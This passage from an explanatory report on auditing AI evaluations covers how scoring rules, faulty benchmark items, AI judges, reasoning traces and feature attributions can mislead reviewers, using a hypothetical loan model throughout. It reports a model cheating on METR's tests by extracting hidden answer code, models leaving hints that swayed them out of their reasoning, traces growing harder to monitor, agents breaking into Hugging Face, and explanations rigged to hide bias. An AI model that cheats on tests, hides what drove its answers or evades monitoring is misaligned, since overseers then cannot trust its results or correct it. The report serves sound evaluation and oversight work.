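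### One set of runs, three findings

Even when every label is accurate, the result may depend on the rule for combining them. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

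| Runs in which METR detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting those runs as failures is stricter, but undetected cheating would still count as success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

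If METR had published only one row of this table, readers would not have known that the result could differ by a factor of more than 20. The plan should therefore specify how cheating will be treated. Reviewers also need each run's cheating label and the passage that supports it, so that they can recalculate the result under another rule or dispute a label.

METR's post also shows a limit on outside checking. OpenAI had to review and approve the text because the work involved confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

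### Faulty test items

Sometimes the test item is wrong, even though the subject did what it was told and the judge followed the scoring rule. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool for finding such items. BenchGuard gives a language model an item's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and software environment, and asks the model to find contradictions between them.

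The researchers ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of review, including by nine subject-matter experts. They reported 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. The instructions for one task specified a particular file, but the reference solution used a different one. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script searched for the drugs' ordinary names. A subject that followed these instructions could fail, and neither the run log nor the label would show why.

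A second test measured how many known defects the tool could find. Experts had separately corrected 24 problems in 50 bioinformatics tasks from the benchmark BIXBench. Five language models together found 20 of the 24, or 83.3%, while the best single model found 13. All five also reported a problem the experts had missed, a reference solution that dropped two samples even though the instructions didn't mention doing so.

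The audit of the 50 tasks cost less than $15, so an evaluator has little excuse for not running such a check before the tests. However, the five models together produced 383 findings, including many duplicates and minor points, and Tu and colleagues say that experts still have to review what the tool reports. In the loan test, the check would compare the application pairs with the plan, for example to confirm that the two applications in each pair differ only in postcode.

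### How the sample changes a judge's accuracy

Evaluators usually validate an AI judge by comparing its labels with trusted ones on a sample of outputs, and the result depends heavily on the sample. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. Some prompts were neutral, while others pressed the model to answer as if the thing existed. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about the invented thing, using fixed rules and, for unclear cases, an AI judge.

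Precision is the share of flagged responses that the trusted labels confirm. Under the neutral prompt, the same scorer had a precision of 66.7% on a sample rich in difficult responses and 95.8% on a balanced one. Under another prompt, its precision was 63.3% and 96.6%, respectively. The samples were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an evaluator could clearly make a judge look good or bad by choosing which responses to check it on. A sample of hard cases is useful for finding out what the judge gets wrong, but not for estimating how often it is wrong in the full test.

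Crayton's trusted labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the precision figures measure agreement between models. A third model gave the same label as Mistral on 94 of 96 responses, but models can share a mistake, and Crayton acknowledges that nobody has checked the labels by hand.

The scorer's errors also differed between prompts. In the balanced sample, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another. Its overall F1 score, a common summary of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916 and did not show this difference. With so few responses per prompt, the differences could be due to chance. But on 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher under one prompt than under another. The Mistral labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

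The same mechanism could produce the lender's entire result. Suppose the loan model really refused 200 of the 1,000 applicants from each district. Its approvals for Southside more often come with conditions, and the judge mislabels 40 of the 800 Southside approvals as refusals. The report then shows 240 refusals for Southside and 200 for the other district, and the model fails the test because of a gap that doesn't exist, even though the judge labelled 98% of all the letters correctly. A check of the judge therefore has to report its errors for each district separately.

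### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

If a reviewer knows how often the judge errs in each direction, simple algebra can correct the failure rate. Suppose that the lender's judge also searches 1,000 letters for false statements about the applicant and flags 100 of them, or 10%. Its sensitivity is the share of letters with a false statement that it flags, say 0.80. Its specificity is the share of letters without one that it passes, say 0.95. The flags consist of the real failures that the judge caught and the sound letters that it wrongly flagged:

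observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the lender's numbers, this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Counting letters confirms it. About 67 letters contain a false statement, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 933 sound letters, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms.

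Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of outputs people can check. The interval can be wide. If people had estimated the lender's sensitivity from 100 letters with false statements and its specificity from 100 without, the 95% interval would run from 0% to about 12%. Checking 1,000 letters without false statements instead of 100 would narrow it to roughly 4% to 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* makes the point more generally.

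According to that 2026 paper, when failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so most of the human checking should go to outputs without a violation.

When a failure is rare, it may be better to estimate its rate without the judge. If people read 200 randomly chosen letters and found 13 with false statements, the interval for the rate would be about 4% to 11%. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge does better than human labels alone only for some combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity. The judge could still help people find letters with false statements.

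The correction fails in some cases. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in either figure produce large changes in the result. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity. This happened with the coffee assistant, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction could have recovered the true rate from the automatic check. A report of no failures needs a human check of outputs that the judge passed.

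The error rates must also apply to the outputs in question. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing error rates from an earlier test to save money is justified only if the judge errs at effectively the same rates in the new one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. The study reports the counts behind the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), so readers can redo the correction. It also discloses that the calibration sample contained no pairs in which people wrote both reviews, and that applying the same error rates to those pairs is an untested assumption.

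For a reviewer to make or check such a correction, a report has to give:

- the judge's model version and full instructions, or the detector's code and version
- the number of outputs that the judge flagged, passed and left unscored, for each group the report compares
- four counts from the check of the judge, again for each group: failures flagged, failures missed, sound outputs flagged and sound outputs passed
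- how the evaluator drew the checked sample, including any deliberate excess of hard cases
- who supplied the trusted labels, whether they were people or models, whether they could see the judge's labels, and how often they agreed with one another.

A single accuracy figure can't replace the four counts. The judge in the last example labels 94% of the letters correctly, but a judge that passed every letter without reading it would still get 93% right.

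## Reasoning traces: how far they show why a result was reached

Even a perfectly accurate judge can only count the lender's refusals, not explain why the loan model refused 40 more applicants from Southside than from Northside. A reviewer could look for the explanation in the model's reasoning trace, which may give a reason for every decision, but that reason may not be the real one. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

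### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each through a large calculation over all the text so far, including its own. It writes its reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, in the same way. The trace can influence the answer because it is part of the text used to calculate that answer. But the trace contains only the chosen words, not the calculations behind them, so a postcode in the prompt can affect a decision without appearing in the trace.

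Training doesn't guarantee that reasoning traces are accurate. Developers typically reward reasoning models for correct final answers, which doesn't directly encourage accurate descriptions of how the models reached them. Rewarding clean-looking traces can make them less accurate. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising particular content in traces pushes models to hide bad intentions without changing their behaviour.

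Models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes other research that detected unfaithful traces by looking for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The reasoning in at least one of the two traces must be wrong, and a bias towards answering yes may explain both answers better than either trace does.

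How much a model relies on its reasoning trace depends on the task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) builds on the finding that, on sufficiently hard tasks, the written working becomes a necessary part of the calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines this by planting errors in traces and checking whether the rest of the output follows them. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the trace. A loan decision based on five entries in a form is an easy task, so the model may well not rely on its trace there either.

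### The hint test, step by step

The most common test of faithfulness plants a cue in the question. Anthropic compares it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student mentions the note. It works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
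3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the one in the cue.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

The lender's paired applications already form such a test, with the postcode as the cue. Suppose the model refused only the Southside applicant in 40 pairs and never refused only the Northside one. If 10 of those 40 Southside traces mention the district, the model's faithfulness score is 25%. The other 960 pairs don't count, because the postcode didn't change the decision. Answers also vary from run to run, so the evaluator should repeat some questions without any cue to see how many answers change anyway.

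In 2025, Anthropic ran the hint test on two models and summarised the results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. On potentially harmful prompts, the rates fell to 20% and 29%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. Unfaithful traces in the study were also longer than faithful ones, which *Lie to Me* (2026) calls paradoxical. A trace's length and detail therefore don't show that it is faithful.

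The rates were also lower on harder questions. A hint that supplies the answer removes the need for any working, so this need not conflict with the idea that hard tasks force a model to write out its working. Anthropic limits its conclusion to settings like the one it tested, where the task doesn't require written reasoning.

In the loan test, if traces mention the district in only 25% of the refusals caused by the postcode, a reviewer learns very little from a trace that doesn't mention it. Of the 240 Southside refusals, 40 (17%) are due to the postcode. Of the 230 whose traces don't mention the district, 30 (13%) are, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance of discrimination by only 4 percentage points.

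### More than 9,000 trials on 11 models

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports 9,154 trials, run in December 2025, in which 11 models answered multiple-choice exam questions. Almost all the questions contained a hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was a tag marking option B as verified, and another was the sentence "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." The main experiment compared three sets of instructions.

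| Instructions to the model | Trials | Responses that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that someone is monitoring the reasoning | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| The same, with an order to look for hints and report them | 1,969 | 100% |

The notice made no statistically significant difference. Under the plain instructions, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, although the Qwen model completed very few trials. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of the plain trials. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chose not to report them. This conclusion is too strong, because the question itself may prompt a yes, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

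Ordering models to report hints caused two problems in smaller follow-up experiments. In 150 of 220 trials (68.2%) where the question contained no hint, models given this order still reported one. In another experiment, the order cut correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that matched a wrong hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. An evaluator that orders the loan model to declare every influence on its decisions could therefore get false declarations, as well as decisions that differ from those the model makes in normal use.

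Models followed the hint about a user's belief most often, in 45.5% of trials, but mentioned it in only 43.6%. They mentioned the hint about a textbook's supposed answer in 71.8%. If a lender's prompts sometimes include a loan officer's opinion, it is worth testing whether that opinion influences the result.

The headline figure of 20.7%, however, covers all the plain trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't a faithfulness rate and can't be compared with Anthropic's 25%. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and didn't mention a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified. The tag had no visible effect, so leaving it out concealed nothing about the answer. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials without the order to report, and in none of the trials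 with it. Some of those 382 may be coincidence, because Mehta didn't first ask the same questions without hints.

Mehta also used keywords to detect mentions, with no human check. One keyword was "hint", and the paper describes no exception for denials, so a response such as "I see no hints" may have counted as a false report. The questions also differed between conditions, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the study gives good reason to test any reporting instruction on questions without hints before relying on it.

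### Fluent reasoning behind wrong verdicts

A trace can be faithful and still describe bad reasoning. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models whether transactions in a synthetic banking dataset were part of money laundering. They then searched 1,000 traces for the elements of a proper analysis. To pass, a trace had to mention at least two kinds of account feature, two named laundering patterns and two kinds of structural sign of such a pattern.

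Of the 470 traces with correct verdicts, 397 (84.5%) passed the check, as did 298 (56.2%) of the 530 with incorrect verdicts. A reviewer would know that a trace had passed but not whether its verdict was correct. Of the 695 traces that passed, 57% had a correct verdict, compared with 47% of the whole sample. The researchers chose the sample by outcome, so a bank would see different percentages, but passing the check is still weak evidence that a verdict is correct. It may be even weaker than it looks, since 148 traces were empty and failed automatically.

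A wrong reasoning trace can sound convincingly expert. The model GPT-OSS-120B classified a harmless transaction as suspicious with a confidence of 0.8, citing a "dominant hub" with an "extremely high out-degree" (an account that pays many others). But the trace compared the transfers to two patterns, fan-out and gather-scatter, while the verdict named a third, stack. A careful reader could have caught that contradiction without knowing the right answer.

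Nitarach and colleagues don't blame the models' errors on reasoning alone, because the prompts never marked which transaction to judge. In 324 of the 3,753 cases from which the researchers drew their sample, that transaction was missing from the data altogether. But this makes the result more worrying for a reviewer, because the models produced the expected vocabulary even though the prompts didn't make clear what to analyse. The length of a reasoning trace was no guide to whether the answer was right either, since some models wrote more when they were right and others when they were wrong.

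A regulator's checklist of phrases that a good trace should contain would test only the trace's wording. Reviewers need to check the trace's factual claims against the data the model received.

### What traces reveal that outputs hide

Despite these weaknesses, traces are still worth requiring, because they can contain evidence that appears nowhere else. In the loan test, even if the letters were impeccable, a trace could show that the subject planned to count applicants' addresses against them or that the evaluator misinterpreted a polite refusal. It could also show the subject writing that the applications come in pairs, so this is probably a fairness test. The reviewer would then have reason to doubt that the subject will behave the same way with real customers.

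Low rates of mention matter less when the behaviour recurs. In the loan example, 10 of the 240 traces behind the Southside refusals mention the district. A reviewer who reads 20 of the 240 at random has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of those ten, and a search of all 240 would find them all. This is a good reason to ask for every trace. Having every trace doesn't help with a rare act that leaves only one, and Anthropic concluded from its hint test that monitoring traces is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably.

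The best-known case for reading traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that because today's models reason in ordinary language, people or other software can monitor that reasoning for the intent to misbehave. The paper calls this opportunity fragile because a change in training methods or model design could end it.

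Monitorability is the degree to which someone reading the trace can detect the behaviour they are looking for. It differs from faithfulness, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that neither can substitute for the other. A trace might omit half the causes of a decision and still contain the sentence that reveals a plan, while a perfectly faithful trace might be so long or technical that the reader misses that sentence.

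Davies and Bearman break monitorability down into five conditions:

- the trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning
- it is in readable human language
- it reflects the model's actual computation
- the monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows in it
- reading it adds something to watching the model's actions alone.

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report on some of these conditions, but none on all five. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, which are hard for outsiders to repeat.

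*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures even when the first condition was met and the model needed its written reasoning. The study tested only harmless behaviours, on models with at most 31 billion parameters. The researchers also point out that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by naming every attribute as influential. For example, a loan model that began each trace with "I have considered income, debts, job, postcode and amount" would always mention the postcode without showing whether it affected the decision. An evaluator scoring a hint test should therefore check whether the trace gives the cue a role in the decision.

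A recent incident suggests that monitoring can be useful in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement of what might have happened, so it is suggestive at most.

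There are already signs that reasoning traces are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, but OpenAI takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that go beyond the trace. Google DeepMind has also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it maintains that the model's traces are still legible. A rule that relied on traces alone could become much less useful within a few model generations.

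### Withheld and summarised traces

Reviewers often can't get the raw trace, and customers of many recent commercial models get only a summary. Developers withhold raw traces because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman accept these reasons as legitimate and propose that developers give raw traces to qualified third parties instead of the public.

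*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases, across 12 open-weight models, in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its reply, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A reviewer with only the replies would therefore have learned of the hint in about 33% of cases, and one who also had the traces in about 88%.

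These rates are much higher than those Anthropic measured in 2025, but they don't show that models have become more honest. The two studies used different models and may have counted different things as an acknowledgement. Mehta's low figures may also be partly due to withheld traces, since the keyword search covered the models' responses and some models may have mentioned the hint only in reasoning that the responses left out.

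A summary is better than nothing, but the system that writes it can introduce errors by leaving out a revealing remark or obscuring a contradiction. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agents' execution traces (run logs together with any reflections the agents wrote) and asked it to explain in plain language what each agent had done. When people compared 26 of these free-form narratives with the traces, they rejected 46% as unfaithful.

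An AI judge was a poor safeguard. Of the 23 narratives that both it and people rated, it gave 83% a favourable overall rating, while people gave one to only 22%. The narratives described whole runs, so a provider's summaries of a model's reasoning may have a different error rate. But a report that quotes such a summary should at least label it as a summary and name the system that wrote it.

### Stated intent beside logged action

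Vineis and colleagues also tried a more disciplined method, the structured report. It first splits the agent's task into small requirements that someone can check one by one. For each step, a language model then makes provisional judgments about whether the agent's next action depends on a requirement being settled and whether the log contains evidence that it is. Each judgment must cite a specific log entry, and software discards those that don't. Fixed rules then compare the action with the evidence and label any mismatch. A language model turns the report into a narrative only at the end.

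To measure accuracy, people made their own reports from 32 logs. The structured reports matched 81.6% of the entries in the human-made reports. When the same language model filled in the same form in one go, without the intermediate checks, it matched only 6.1%. For both methods, one wrong detail made the whole entry wrong. The form alone evidently helped little, and the improvement came from the checks. People also read 32 narratives based on the checked reports and rejected none as unfaithful to the log. The 32 logs came from agents answering only 12 questions in total, so the method still needs testing on other work, including evaluations.

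A reviewer can make the same comparison by hand. In the loan test, they might find these mismatches between the evaluator's trace and the run log.

| Evaluator's trace | Run log | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Before testing, I'll check that the applications in each pair differ only in postcode" | No comparison before the first application goes out | The evaluator went ahead as if it had done the check |
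| "All 2,000 applications received a reply" | 60 timeouts among the Southside applications | The statement is false and 60 results are missing |
| "I'm rerunning the test because of a server fault" | No server error, and a complete first run with a larger gap | The evaluator may have rerun the test to get a better result |
| "The judge's labels look consistent" | A tool response listing 30 letters that the judge labelled differently the second time | The evaluator had contrary evidence and ignored it |

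The method of Vineis and colleagues needs one change before auditors use it. It accepts the agent's own text as evidence, so a sentence the agent wrote can be enough for a requirement to count as supported. An evaluator could write "I have checked all the pairs" without checking them, and the report would show no mismatch. For an audit, only entries the evaluator didn't write, such as tool responses, should count as proof that it took an action.

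Comparing a reasoning trace with the log works even when the trace is unfaithful, because a false statement about an action conflicts with the log whatever its cause. The comparison requires a complete log and covers only statements about things that the log records. If a loan model writes that it refused an applicant because of high debts, no log entry can confirm or refute that. To test the claim, the reviewer has to change the debts or the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

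## Feature attributions: what they measure and where they mislead

A reviewer who wants to test the loan model by changing an entry on the form may not know which one to change, and the entries can act in combination. A feature attribution is meant to cover all the entries by giving each one a number for its share in the result. The meaning of these numbers depends on choices that a report can easily omit.

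### The Shapley value and its reference group

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to split a game's winnings fairly among cooperating players. In feature attribution, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output. Suppose the lender's model uses only income and postcode, and gives these refusal probabilities for one Southside applicant.

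| What the model knows | Refusal probability |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor postcode | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The model can receive the two entries in either order. If income comes first, it adds 0.10 and the postcode then adds 0.30. If the postcode comes first, it adds 0.20 and income then adds 0.20. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value is the average over both, which is 0.15 for income and 0.25 for the postcode. These sum to 0.40, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.60.

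For any number of features d, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the output when the model is given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is added. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, which is always one half when the model has two features.

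But a real model can't work from a half-empty form. To find the result for "income only", the software keeps the applicant's income, fills in postcodes from the forms of other people, called the reference group, and averages the outputs. Suppose the numbers above used all the lender's applicants as the reference group, and someone repeats the calculation with only applicants from poor districts. The probability is now 0.45 with neither entry known, 0.50 with either one alone, and still 0.60 with both. Each entry adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.075.

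The model, the applicant and the decision are the same as before, but the postcode's share has fallen from 0.25 to 0.075 and no longer exceeds that of income. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this applicant does worse than the average applicant, and the second explains why she does worse than people who mostly share the disadvantage of a poor district. A reviewer who reads only that "the postcode added 0.075" can't check or interpret the figure, because both require knowing the reference group.

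The rule for filling in the missing entries also affects the attributions. Drawing postcodes at random can produce applicants who don't exist, such as very high earners in the poorest street. Some versions avoid this by drawing only from people with similar incomes. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which this kind of calculation gave large attributions to irrelevant features. A lender whose model ignored postcodes could appear to use them simply because postcodes are a clue to income.

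### LIME, gradients and internal features

SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. LIME, the main alternative, makes many altered copies of the application and gets the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and reports the weights as attributions. Both methods can work by sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

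Gradient methods measure how fast a model's output changes when an input feature changes by a tiny amount. They need access to the model's internals. A variant called Integrated Gradients averages these slopes along a straight path from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real one. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by the difference between that feature's real and baseline values.

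Gradients and Shapley values can differ widely even when both are computed correctly. Suppose a model refuses everyone earning under £20,000 and treats all higher incomes alike. For an applicant on £12,000, the gradient for income is zero, because a few pounds more would change nothing, but the Shapley value for income is large if most of the reference group earns over £20,000.

A language model receives tokens instead of columns of figures. An evaluator can attribute the output to single tokens, but a postcode may span several, and deleting one may leave text that no applicant would write. Treating each entry on the form as one feature and replacing the whole entry is usually clearer. Attribution methods explain a number, and a decision letter is text, so the evaluator must also choose a number to explain, such as the probability of refusal.

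Attributing the output to features inside the model produces white-box evidence, which comes from the model's internal states as opposed to its inputs and outputs. Three tools are common:

- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a mix of many features, of which only a few are active at once. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
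- The logit lens takes the internal state partway through the calculation and converts it into a ranking of next tokens, as if the model had stopped there.
- Steering adds or subtracts a chosen pattern of internal activity while the model runs, to see how the output changes.

In the loan test, a feature labelled "poor neighbourhood" might become active whenever "Southside" appears in the input. That would suggest the model represents Southside as a poor neighbourhood, but the model might not use that information in its decision. If steering against the feature lowered the loan refusal rate, that would be much stronger evidence that it does. Even then, the label is somebody's interpretation, and heavy steering can put the model into states that never occur in normal operation.

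### One method, two runs

An exact Shapley calculation covers 2^(d−1) sets for each feature, where d is the number of features. The five entries on the lender's form require 16 sets per feature, but a form with 21 entries would require more than a million, so SHAP often works from random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results change from one run to the next in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

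In one example, a model trained on German credit data refuses a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three main factors. A second run on the same model and applicant gives three different factors, which are savings, the checking account and credit history. Each run draws a new sample of 100 people to represent the reference group, and other random choices in the method may also differ.

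The researchers found that such disagreement was widespread across four datasets and five types of model, even for predictions that the models made with high confidence. It is easy to miss when a report compares only the size of the numbers. Suppose one run gives the postcode 0.051 and debts 0.049, and the next gives them 0.048 and 0.052. Each number has moved by only 0.003, but the main reason for the refusal has changed. Hwang and colleagues therefore also compared the top three features using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists that share two of their three features contain four distinct features, so they score 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The German example scores 1, the maximum.

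Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations became more stable as the sample grew from 100 people to 1,000. They also tried k-means, a clustering method that replaces the sample with a small set of typical people. Repeated runs then gave more similar explanations, but these could differ sharply from those based on the full reference group, so a repeatable attribution may still be very inaccurate. On the smaller datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did. A lender that retrains its model therefore needs new attributions, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

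One SHAP run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. A reviewer could reasonably accept repeats on a random sample of cases rather than all of them.

### Why a second method doesn't settle it

An obvious safeguard is to check whether a second method agrees. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, news text and images. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. That model was a small network of an older type than today's language models, so the figure may not apply to them.

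On images, agreement between attribution methods seemed to depend on whether they ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which ranked patches, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which ranked single pixels. For a loan model, agreement could similarly depend on whether the methods rank tokens or whole form entries.

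Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree. In a separate online study, where about half the participants were academics, participants were shown conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either applied an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Regulators' staff might do better or worse, but they have no agreed rule to apply either.

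Agreement between feature attribution methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a lender may have trained its model to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement during training.

### When the audited company controls the explanation

*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), is the best-known demonstration of outright manipulation of attributions. It exploits the artificial cases that both methods send to the model. Many of these cases look unlike any real person, so a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built models with a detector that applies a biased rule to real applicants and a harmless rule to the artificial cases, so the attributions describe the harmless rule.

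Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and German borrowers. The biased rule used only race or, for the borrowers, gender. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. The lender's paired test would be harder to fool because its applications resemble real ones. The evaluator would still have to keep the pairs realistic, since a detector could pick out a Southside applicant with an income that nobody in Southside earns.

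A company can also influence the explanation before it trains the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a scenario in which a vendor prepares the data and an auditor can only see the prepared data and query the model. The vendor can move a feature such as race down SHAP's ranking by changing how it encodes that feature, and the auditor has no earlier version of the data to compare. A lender might do something similar by replacing postcodes with a few broad regions.

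A company can also influence explanations without cheating so deliberately. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that whoever provides an explanation normally chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model. All four affect the result, and there is often no single correct choice. On one diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a person on whom they agreed. A lender could train both kinds of model and keep the one whose explanations suited it better, and a reviewer who read the code would find nothing improper.

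Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable when the company and the person receiving them have opposing interests. They add that an examiner who can test an explanation would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly. Their argument is strongest against explanations that a lender prepares. A regulator that computes the attributions itself chooses the method, settings and reference group, although the lender still chooses the model and usually the encoding. But a regulator with that much access can also run direct tests, so attributions are useful to it only if they provide information those tests don't.

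### What even an honest attribution can't tell

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for complete and linear attribution methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a zero attribution does not imply that changing the entry would make no difference, and a positive one does not imply that raising the entry would raise the output. People tend to read attributions in both of these ways. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the reference average. It is linear, roughly, if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect whenever the model simply adds up separate effects.

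In a model that predicts loan refusals from income alone, the Shapley value for income is the applicant's refusal probability minus the average for the reference group. If both are 0.40, the attribution is zero. One such model might give everybody 0.40 whatever they earn. Another might give 0.40 to this applicant and 0.90 to anyone earning £1,000 less, with lower values at other incomes that bring the average back to 0.40. Income has the same attribution in both models, although in the second, earning £1,000 less would probably lead to a refusal.

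The theorem extends this to any flexible class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size. For any attribution and any pattern of behaviour on inputs close to the applicant's, some model in the class has both. A test based only on the attribution therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed which way a change in a feature would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The tabular experiments left out categorical features such as postcodes. The theorem doesn't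 cover features with only a few possible values, or linear models, for which most methods give the right answer.

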